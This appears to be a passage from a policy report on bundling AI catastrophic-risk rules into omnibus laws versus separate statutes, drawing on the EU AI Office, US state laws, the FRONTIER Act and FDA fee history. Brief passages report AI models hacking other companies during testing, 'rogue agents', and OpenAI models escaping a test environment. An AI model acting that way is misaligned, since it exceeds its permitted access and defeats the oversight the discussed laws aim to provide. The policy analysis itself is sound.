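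The figure of 71 that Politis reported at about the same time covers both the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance. The compliance unit therefore had 35 people if the safety unit had 36, and at most 30 if the safety unit still had more than 40.

The only real conflict is between the counts of 36 and "over 40", which seem to describe the same unit. Some people may have left between the two counts, or one may have included temporary staff. Either way, just over a quarter of the Office worked mainly on the most dangerous models.

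The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027, which would bring them to about 111 people if nobody leaves. That is well below outside estimates of need. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that in December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 people in those units. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

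These estimates are opinions about how intensively the Office should supervise companies, and the two don't count exactly the same jobs. As a rough comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, even though it had no AI law to enforce. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the EU's Office.

Bundling is only one possible reason for the gap. The Office has well over 100 responsibilities, but it has also struggled to fill its jobs. When Transformer examined its hiring in 2025, the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. Virkkunen's later figure of "more than 140" suggests it fell short of that goal.

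The AI Office's job postings offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn millions. It can hire only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring also takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. An EU agency that dealt only with catastrophic risk would face most of the same problems if it followed the same hiring rules.

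### How bundling affected the systemic-risk duties

Bundling probably helped the systemic-risk duties become law. By the time ChatGPT made general-purpose models a political issue, legislators had been working on the Act for more than a year and a half, so they could add a chapter to a bill that many governments wanted to finish. A separate bill would have started from the beginning, and the three governments that opposed binding rules could have concentrated on defeating it. But bundling also gave those governments more influence over the chapter, because they could threaten to hold up the whole Act.

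The evidence on enforcement is harder to interpret because the AI Office gained its powers just after a series of widely reported hacks. The earlier example suggests that an overloaded agency gives prevention more attention after an incident and less in quiet years. The Office's quick start fits that pattern, but an agency that always takes systemic risk seriously might also have started quickly.

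The preceding year was less encouraging. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel to monitor the most capable models until its enforcement powers began, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it did not appoint the panel until June 1, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel did not exist for ten of those twelve months. The Office was also still looking for a head of its safety unit in the autumn of 2025. Slow hiring could explain both delays, so they don't show that other duties took staff away from safety.

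The July 2026 amendments increased that danger. The Office now oversees many everyday uses of AI, including chatbots made by the developers of the underlying models. Its public complaint tool covers these AI systems, while reports about general-purpose models come through channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models. Public complaints will therefore add to the visible workload on everyday harms but not on catastrophic risk. As the multitask model predicts, this could draw staff toward duties with results that are easier to count.

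The Office also supports the development and use of AI, which gives it the kind of conflicting role that Carrigan linked to worse performance in American agencies. The separate safety unit gives some protection against this conflict, but managers can still move people between units.

The dispute over the hacking incidents points to a more specific problem with bundling. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority, because both companies were testing their models at the time. The exemption makes sense for most products the Act covers, such as hiring software, which can't reject anyone while it is still in development. But a frontier model can attack another company before its developer has released it.

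The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test stops being a laboratory exercise once the model enters another company's systems. Virkkunen said on October 9 that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). The drafters of a narrow law could also write a bad exemption, but they would not need wording that fits hiring software and toys as well. If the lawyers are right, hiring more people at the AI Office would not close the gap.

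## Judging separate laws and a split bill in the United States

The EU covered all four recurring targets in one statute. American states have mostly passed separate laws with one main target each, so their record shows how a duty fares when it isn't combined with unrelated provisions. Congress offers a different comparison because, in the summer of 2026, the sponsors of an omnibus draft removed its catastrophic-risk provisions and introduced them as a separate bill.

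| Law | Main target | Main duties | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Preventing catastrophes | Safety framework, incident reports | Attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Preventing catastrophes | Safety framework, incident reports | Attorney general and a new state office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Reducing discrimination | Risk management, impact assessments | Attorney general | Replaced before it took effect |
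| New York City's Local Law 144 | Reducing discrimination in hiring | Yearly bias audits, notices to applicants | City consumer and worker department | Enforceable since July 2023 |

### California's two attempts

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that aimed only to prevent AI catastrophes. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, put in place a way to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

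Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, even though it had no unrelated chapters to draw opposition. He objected that it applied strict rules to the largest models regardless of how people used them, while smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Large developers and several California Democrats in Congress had also opposed it.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not punish employees who report serious dangers. The law has no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing risky models, and legislators removed an audit requirement from an earlier draft. Wiener had to satisfy a governor who had already vetoed one version. The milder terms are hard to explain as a trade for concessions on another subject, because the two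 bills had almost the same target.

SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and penalizes developers that break theirs. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as highly capable at hacking, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

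The dispute shows one benefit of the law, since an outside group could compare a company's conduct with the promises in its published framework. But the company chose the wording of those promises, and vague ones are harder to break.

Outsiders know even less about incidents. Developers report them to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. Until then, nobody outside the state government can count the reports or see how quickly officials responded.

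SB 53 is also only partly separate. California put the safety duty in a separate statute, but only the attorney general can seek its penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The same office also enforces consumer, antitrust, environmental and civil rights laws.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law largely follows SB 53, drops the ban, and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

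Like California's governor, Hochul obtained a milder version of a law with one target. Companies had lobbied against the stricter version, and she could point to SB 53 as a standard they already had to meet.

New York did keep two stricter features. Developers have to report a safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

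That office could make it useful to compare New York with California to see what bundling an enforcer into a law changes. From January 2027, the same few companies will have similar duties in both states, but New York will have a specialized office while California relies on its attorney general. Researchers could compare how many frameworks each state reviews, how many questions it asks and how long it takes to respond to the same incident. The comparison would be imperfect because New York's shorter deadline will bring it some reports earlier, and a company that fixes a problem for one state will usually have fixed it for the other.

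### Colorado's postponements

Colorado's AI Act shows that a narrow law can fail before anyone enforces it. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but published his reservations and urged legislators to revise it before its planned start in February 2026. They tried in August 2025, during a special session called mainly to close a state budget gap. Software developers and the businesses that use their products could not agree on who should be liable for a biased decision. The legislature gave up on a rewrite and delayed the law's start to June 30, 2026.

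In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's act for criticism. When xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, the department joined the case. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, seven weeks before it was due to take effect. The new law relies on notices and human review, and takes effect in January 2027.

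The law's narrowness did not protect its discrimination duties, because opponents objected to the duties themselves. The EU also postponed its main rules against discrimination by AI systems, although those rules were part of a broad statute. Both sets of duties applied to thousands of ordinary employers, lenders and schools, and many of them did not know how to comply. A frontier-safety law, by contrast, applies to a handful of companies with large legal departments, and some of these companies already publish safety frameworks.

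### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test of a narrow law because the city has been able to enforce it since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants or employees seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the previous year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

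The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.6, and the employer has to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result, keep using the tool, and still comply. The law also doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

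The 95% may not all have been breaking the law. Some employers may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, because the city's rules apply only if a tool largely replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor. An employer makes that decision privately and doesn't have to explain it. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. An inspector who relied on public websites would have the same problem.

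In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in about two years. Operators at the city's 311 helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

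The second review is the stronger evidence, because both teams examined the same companies under the same law. The vague definition of a covered tool can't explain on its own why the department found 1 case and the auditors found 17. The auditors called their cases only "potential" violations, and some might turn out not to be violations. But even if half were not, the department would have missed most of the rest.

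The fines would not deter many employers either. The first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. An employer that used one for a full year could therefore be fined about $546,500. If the chance of getting caught were 1%, the expected fine would be only about $5,500 a year.

New York City received hardly any complaints under Local Law 144, which complicates one assumption made in applying the multitask model to AI, that duties on everyday harms will attract more attention than duties on disasters because victims can complain. An applicant who hears nothing back from an employer cannot tell whether software or a person made the decision, and failing to tell applicants about the software is itself one of the violations. Discrimination by software can therefore be almost as hard for an enforcer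 to detect as a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone.

Putting a duty in its own law instead of an omnibus law therefore didn't prevent weak enforcement, even with one target, a few clear duties and a named enforcer. The department also licenses businesses in dozens of industries and enforces paid sick leave, among other work, so the case can't show how a specialized enforcer would have done. The frontier-safety laws have two advantages over this one. They cover only a few companies, and those companies can't as easily argue that they fall outside a definition based on computing power and revenue.

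### The omnibus draft of June 2026

While states wrote their own laws, AI companies asked Congress to replace them with a national rule. Trump's executive order could direct lawsuits and threaten to withhold federal money, but only Congress or a court can cancel a state statute. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, supporters of preemption needed to offer something in return, such as a federal safety law.

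The Great American AI Act draft of June 4, 2026, included that offer in a much larger package. Only one of its four titles dealt with frontier AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In its commentary, the Institute for Law & AI counted 45 sections and considered many of them mostly irrelevant to catastrophic risk, such as one on preparing schoolteachers for AI.

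The bill's breadth did not win over the sponsors' own parties. Within hours, a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft because it did "not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of labor unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed the preemption of state laws. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to Brett Guthrie, a committee chairman, rather than Obernolte for an AI bill.

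The AFL-CIO opposed the draft even though it contained a whole title on the workforce, including the duty to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs. If bundling had worked as a logroll, these provisions should have brought labor unions into the coalition. They may have softened the opposition, but the AFL-CIO did not value them enough to accept the loss of state laws.

### What changed between June and July

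On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan, with four cosponsors, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. The main differences from the June draft are:

| Feature | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Frontier safety, workforce, cybersecurity, research | Frontier safety |
| Developers covered | Those with over $500 million in revenue | Every developer above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger ones |
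| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Compliance audits | Twice a year | Once a year |
| Emergency suspension of a model | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Preempted state laws | Laws on the development of AI models | Laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |

The July bill's three levels of coverage closed a gap in the June draft. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy pointed out in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) that, under the draft, a company with plenty of investment but no sales could have trained a very dangerous model without any of the duties. Under the July bill, such a company would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three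 years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed verification organization to assess its safety work continuously. Parshall estimated that about five companies would reach this top level.

The largest addition is the emergency power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding of risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Disobeying the order could cost $10 million a day. Because the power covers internal use, it would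 avoid the gap that the EU AI Act may have for models still in testing.

The summary also gives the verification organizations an unusual standard. They would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because this standard sets no fixed target for risk, a developer that expected enormous benefits could use it to defend an enormous risk.

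### What the split cost the safety provisions

The FRONTIER Act is devoted to catastrophic risk but omits whistleblower protections, which serve that target. The June draft protected whistleblowers throughout the AI industry, and Parshall considered that its best-designed provision. The July bill does let members of the public report incidents confidentially, and an employee could use that channel, but they might lose their job for it.

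The most likely explanation for the omission is that the sponsors divided the draft by committee instead of by target. Trahan's office described the new bill as an updated version of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions". Protection against dismissal usually falls under labor law and goes to a different committee, even when its purpose is to expose dangerous models. The sponsors did not give their reason, so this is a guess. Anyone splitting a bill could check the discarded chapters for instruments that also serve the target being kept.

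The split also separated the safety duties from some of the funding. The June draft paired funding for CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, with duties on audits and incident reports. The July bill gives those duties to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Parshall noted that the bill provides no money for the post and lets the Commerce Secretary choose the official without Senate approval.

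Congress normally decides actual spending in separate bills, so the missing sum is less serious than it seems. A different bill by Obernolte would put CAISI into law and authorize its funding. A House committee advanced that bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Congress could now pass only one of the two bills, which would create the duties without the budget or the reverse.

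On the other hand, the new under secretary's duties under the bill would all concern frontier AI. Under the June draft, CAISI would have done the same work alongside many unrelated duties. The split therefore reduced bundling in the enforcer's duties as well as in the statute. Whether enforcement would improve depends partly on the under secretary's powers. Parshall found no authority in the bill to demand documents or issue subpoenas, so the under secretary would depend on what developers chose to include in their reports and what the auditors found.

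State attorneys general could partly make up for a weak federal enforcer. Those who opted in would receive the audit reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. In its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), Representative Trahan's office defended the same arrangement in the June draft by saying that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". But only the Commerce Secretary could order a suspension.

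### The sponsors' reasons and the groups that changed their minds

The sponsors gave reasons for a targeted bill but did not explain in detail why they set the other chapters aside. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), the announcement from Representative Obernolte's office, cosponsor Scott Franklin praised the bill's focus on a few large companies and its exemption of startups. Scott Peters said comments from researchers and civil society had produced a better bill. Suhas Subramanyam said Congress needed a bill "that can actually pass this Congress". Parshall guessed that the discarded chapters had been included for bargaining.

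The escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment may have increased the urgency. Erin Houchin, another cosponsor, cited it two days after the company announced it. The escape probably had little influence on the bill's text. U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) is date-stamped July 22, one day after the announcement, and the sponsors had been revising the draft for seven weeks.

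Several groups viewed the July bill more favorably than the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy organization, opposed the draft but called the bill the best proposal so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, had opposed the draft's preemption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed some of the revisions but did not endorse the bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, found the new version "meaningfully better". Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, but expected it to be hard to pass.

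The quotations from Calvin and Bullock come from *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a collection published by Trahan's office, which had no reason to include critics. The collection is still useful evidence about why some people changed their minds, because the speakers gave their reasons. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, cited the narrower preemption and the strong audit rules.

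Public Knowledge had the same priority. According to Representative Trahan's office, the group's central objection in June was that the preemption was too broad, and the revision addressed it. Neither Purser nor Public Knowledge gave the removal of the workforce or research chapters as a reason. The sponsors rewrote the preemption clause when they split the bill, but they could have made the same change in a 269-page bill, so the new support can't be credited to the split alone.

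The narrower bill has not moved faster so far. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action in September. The bill will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

### The bargain that survived

The FRONTIER Act covers one subject, but it aims both to prevent catastrophes and to give developers a single national rule. These targets are distinct by the earlier test because Congress could create a uniform rule that requires almost nothing, or impose strict federal duties and let every state add its own.

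The two targets also appeal to different people. Safety groups mainly want the federal duties, while many Republicans and AI companies mainly want to remove the state laws. In the announcement from Representative Obernolte's office, for example, Houchin defended the June draft as an alternative to "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Combining the two targets in one bill is a logroll, like the one between Ames and Brook in the earlier voting example. The sponsors removed the trades over jobs and research but kept this one.

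The July clause would displace fewer state laws than the June version. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, including biased hiring software, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The laws it would displace are those on catastrophic risk, and the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would permanently lose many of their powers to address risks such as biological weapons.

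Critics also object to the timing. The preemption would take effect at once, but ARI expects the market for private auditors to take years to develop. The rules for licensing the auditors would not be due until 180 days after the law passed. In the meantime, states could not enforce their own versions of these duties, and parts of the federal system would not exist yet. AVERI wanted the state laws to remain until their replacements were ready.

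Parshall found a more serious flaw in how the two halves fit together, but thought one sentence would fix it. No clause makes the preemption depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the duty to publish reports as a violation of free speech, the ban on state laws could remain. Companies would then keep their protection from state laws, while the public would lose the reports it was supposed to get in return.

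This is a form of bundling that separate statutes don't prevent. The safety duties and the preemption each depend on votes that the other attracts, just as unrelated chapters of an omnibus law might. The effect on public safety depends on whether the federal duties are stronger than the state duties they replace. They are much stronger than SB 53 on emergency orders and continuous assessment. The bill contains no whistleblower protections, but its preemption clause probably would not override California's protections for employees, which concern neither audits nor reports.

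Trahan proposed revisions on November 19, after her party had won control of Congress. They would let stronger state laws stand, making the federal duties a minimum. They would also add corrective orders, which could require a company to fix a problem that is too serious for a fine but not urgent enough for a suspension. A new dedicated office would separate the enforcers further than the July bill did.

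The revisions would remove much of what the bill's Republican supporters gained from it, because developers would still have to follow California's rules wherever those were stricter than the federal ones. If the earlier trade was necessary to get Republican votes, the revised bill may offer safety advocates better terms but be less likely to pass.

### Rival federal bills

Other proposals show that a bill's breadth does not reliably indicate how strict it is. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, published a draft of almost 300 pages in March 2026. It combined online protections for children, rights for performers over copies of their voices, rules against political bias in AI systems, and duties on catastrophic risk. It would also have displaced state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The broadest of these proposals therefore made a similar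 trade to the narrow FRONTIER Act, which would have displaced the same state laws.

Anthropic circulated its own, narrower bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act first and defend the order afterward. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the company admitted the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

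The difference between acting first and suing first could matter a great deal if a model were already spreading or attacking other systems. That difference does not depend on how many subjects either bill covers.

A narrow scope did not get a bill through the Senate either. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, worked with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune, on legislation that Cruz described as addressing catastrophic risks from "biological or nuclear threats". Its subject was narrower than even the FRONTIER Act's, and Thune controlled the Senate's schedule. At one point it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027, according to Semafor. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

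### The Congress that begins in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). They have not decided whether to pursue one AI bill or several. The House Democratic commission that rejected the June draft planned to give its own framework to party leader Hakeem Jeffries by the end of 2026. Senate Democrats were still debating how to set AI rules quickly, according to the Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

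The senator in that headline is John Hickenlooper of Colorado. In a letter dated November 19 (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he asked the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a plan they could start on the first day. The letter mentions jobs for young people, energy bills and farmers' water supplies alongside catastrophic incidents, but the policies it proposes are mostly about safety: independent evaluation of models, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and possibly a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control.

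Van Hollen answered with a plan to advance several bipartisan bills on safety, affordability and national security. He favored mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the harm their products cause, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). Separate bills would let senators vote on safety without also voting on data centers. But senators could also pass the popular electricity bill first and run out of time for the rest.

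Both senators also want a new committee. Hickenlooper suggested a Senate select committee, and Van Hollen a joint committee of both chambers. Such a committee could help with either kind of bill, because even the one-subject FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and an omnibus law would go to many more. However, Hickenlooper expected the new committee to complement the existing ones, so it might add another group to the negotiations without removing any.

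Preemption will remain part of those negotiations. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even then they would need at least four Republicans. They would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto, and Trump has sought to displace state AI laws since 2025. Democrats can now refuse the terms of the July bill, but they can't pass a safety law without offering Republicans something, whether the bill has four titles or one.

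## Protecting catastrophic-risk provisions inside a bundle

A legislator who wants to require AI developers to test their models for catastrophic risks may find that party leaders will support only an omnibus bill. The legislator then has to decide whether the requirement is worth having as part of that bill and how to protect it.

### Comparing a bundle with a separate bill

A simple formula helps with the comparison:

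value = chance of passage × strength kept in bargaining × share enforced

A value of 1 would mean the duty was certain to pass at full strength and would be fully enforced. The numbers below are invented.

| Option | Chance of passage | Strength kept | Share enforced | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bill | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Bundle | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Bundle with protected enforcement | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.22 |

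The bundle is more likely to pass than the separate bill, but bargaining weakens the duty and a busy enforcer neglects part of it. In this example, the bundle is better than the separate bill only if its enforcer carries out more than about 72% of the duty. Nobody has measured that share for a frontier-safety law. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring-audit law suggests it could be far below 60%.

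The chance of passage is also very uncertain. If the separate bill had a 28% chance instead of 25%, it would score slightly more than the protected bundle, and nobody can forecast a vote that precisely. Safeguards can also lose votes. If opponents of the safeguards cut the bundle's chance from 40% to 36%, its value falls just below that of the separate bill.

A fourth factor is survival, the share of a set period after passage, such as ten years, that the duty stays in force. If survival is 0.8 for the separate bill and 0.9 for the protected bundle, their values become 0.16 and 0.20. If the bundle's survival is only 0.7, its value falls slightly below the separate bill's. The evidence on survival is mixed. COBRA's coverage rule has lasted for decades, but Biden's reporting duty was revoked with the rest of his executive order.

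### Separate chapters with their own dates

A drafter can put the catastrophic-risk duty in its own chapter, with its own definitions, start date and enforcer. Legislators can then postpone other chapters without delaying this one, as the EU did in 2026, although missing technical standards explain more of that outcome than the chapter structure does. Separate definitions also help prevent exemptions that suit hiring software from applying to frontier models, which they don't suit.

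Putting the catastrophic-risk provisions in a self-contained chapter with an early start date costs little money and probably loses few votes. But such a chapter is easy to remove because nothing else in the law depends on it, and the early start date helps only if the enforcer has staff by then.

### Severability clauses

A severability clause keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one provision. In an omnibus AI law, such a clause could preserve a safety duty if a free-speech challenge to a chapter on deepfakes succeeds.

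The Affordable Care Act had no general severability clause. In December 2018 a federal judge in Texas ruled the entire act invalid because of one provision, the requirement to have health insurance. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in June 2021 because the challengers had no right to sue. Courts often save the rest of a law even without such a clause, as the Supreme Court did with this act in 2012, so the clause adds only some protection.

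A severability clause can also preserve the wrong half of a bargain. The FRONTIER Act, for example, trades federal safety duties for the preemption of state laws, and a severability clause could leave the preemption in force after a court strikes down the duties. For that pair, the drafter needs a clause that ends the preemption if the duties are struck down.

### Ring-fenced staff

Ring-fencing reserves staff or money for one duty so that managers can't move them to another. It addresses the problem in the multitask model, in which officials favor work that outsiders can count.

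In the earlier invented example, a budget cut left an agency with 50 staff, and its director put all of them on discrimination complaints, for a total public benefit of 31. If the law had reserved 40 staff for preventing catastrophes, only 10 would have worked on complaints, but the total benefit would have been 43. The best division, with 30 staff on prevention and 20 on complaints, had a total benefit of 46. Reserving 60% of the staff instead of a fixed 40 would have produced that division.

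A ban on large cuts is a looser form of ring-fencing. The Coast Guard's ban may have helped its older duties recover, but larger budgets may also have helped. Neither safeguard can fill posts that qualified people don't want. For example, reserving more technical posts at the EU's AI Office would not raise the salaries it offers.

### Fees tied to one duty

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers much better evidence on protected money. Since 1992 drug companies have paid it fees that it can spend only on reviewing new drugs and biological products, such as vaccines. To stop the fees from replacing tax money, Congress also required the FDA to keep spending at least as much from its ordinary budget on these reviews as it had in 1992, adjusted for inflation. Congress later changed the base year to 1997.

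Congress's auditors traced the results in GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002).

| | 1992 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on drug and biologic reviews | 1,277 | 2,346 |
| All other FDA staff | 7,736 | 6,571 |
| Share of spending on other duties | 83% | 71% |

The reviews became much faster. For standard drugs, which offer no major advantage over existing treatments, the median approval time fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

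The fees may also have protected reviewers from later cuts. In April 2025 the FDA began laying off about 3,500 people. The layoffs were meant to spare product reviewers, according to Citeline's *US Likely To Lose Its First Approver Advantage After FDA Layoffs*. Gingery (2026) reported in *US FDA Layoffs Did Not Curtail Some PDUFA Spending* that payroll costs in the drug-fee program rose that fiscal year. By contrast, the division that answered safety questions from doctors and the public lost 75% to 90% of its staff, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. Officials may have had other reasons to spare reviewers, since delays in approving drugs would have angered a powerful industry. They also dismissed many support and policy staff the reviewers relied on.

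The minimum-spending rule has its own risk, because the FDA can't keep a program's fees if it spends less than the minimum on that program. User fees make up $3.3 billion of the agency's $6.9 billion budget, and losing them all would probably halt all reviews of medical products, according to Gaffney (2025) in *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs*. In fiscal year 2024 the medical-device program spent only 16% more than its minimum. A former official told Axios that the program for biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological drugs, had come very close to missing its minimum in each of the four years before that (*FDA cuts threaten medical product review programs*, 2025). An AI law could reduce the fees gradually after a shortfall instead of cutting them off.

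An AI regulator would have a steadier income if it charged each frontier developer every year instead of charging for each new model. From 1998 to 2002 the FDA collected about $57 million less than it had expected because companies submitted fewer applications. Today about 80% of its drug-fee revenue comes from annual charges, Gaffney reports.

However, only a handful of developers would pay, so each would account for a large share of the enforcer's budget. Critics already say that drug fees create conflicts of interest, and the FDA negotiates the size of its fees with the companies that pay them. A legislature could reduce this danger by setting the fee itself and giving companies no say in the enforcer's goals.

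### How protecting reviews affected the FDA's other duties

The FDA had almost the same number of staff in 2000 as in 1992, so adding reviewers left fewer people for its other work. Officials cut resources for reviewing generic and over-the-counter drugs and for inspecting factories. By 2002 the agency no longer routinely inspected the makers of lower-risk medical devices.

The fee law was only one cause. Between 1994 and 2001 the FDA paid about $250 million for pay raises that Congress had ordered but not funded. Almost all of its budget increases were reserved for particular programs, such as food safety and tobacco, so it could not use them for general raises. Each reservation protected one duty but left managers less money to move when costs rose elsewhere.

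The minimum-spending rule added to the pressure. The FDA could not calculate its exact spending on reviews until the end of the year, so it spent more than the minimum to be safe. According to GAO's yearly figures, this excess totaled about $107 million from 1993 to 2001. Congress moved the base year to 1997, when the FDA had exceeded the minimum by 18%, so the higher amount became the new minimum. In 2002 Congress allowed the FDA to fall up to 5% short of the minimum.

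Drug safety advocates objected that the law rewarded speed. Lurie (2002), in *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*, wrote for the consumer group Public Citizen that faster reviews had come with more unsafe approvals. In the group's 1998 survey, FDA reviewers said they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved in the previous three years.

GAO's figures give this objection some support. Of the drugs approved from 1993 to 1996, companies later withdrew 1.56% for safety reasons, compared with 5.34% of those approved from 1997 to 2000. But the FDA replied that such small numbers of withdrawals vary a lot by chance. The rate rose only from 3.10% for drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began to 3.47% for those approved in the eight years after.

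Before 2002, the FDA could use the fees it collected from drug companies to review new drugs, but not for most of its work on monitoring drugs after approval. An AI law that reserved money only for testing models before release could similarly leave the team that responds to incidents underfunded.

The concern about other duties remains. Citeline's *US FDA User Fees* reports that FDA employees feared they would have to cut other work to meet the spending minimums in 2026. People who care about biased hiring software could raise the same concern about an AI agency. In the hypothetical 50-person agency, reserving 40 staff for prevention leaves half as many people for complaints as the best division of staff would.

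### Statutory deadlines

A deadline gives an agency a date by which to finish a particular task, such as writing rules for AI auditors. The main study of how well deadlines work is Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in administrative law* (2008). The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* summarizes their findings that American federal agencies issued rules about 100 days faster on average when they had deadlines, but met those deadlines in only 27% of cases.

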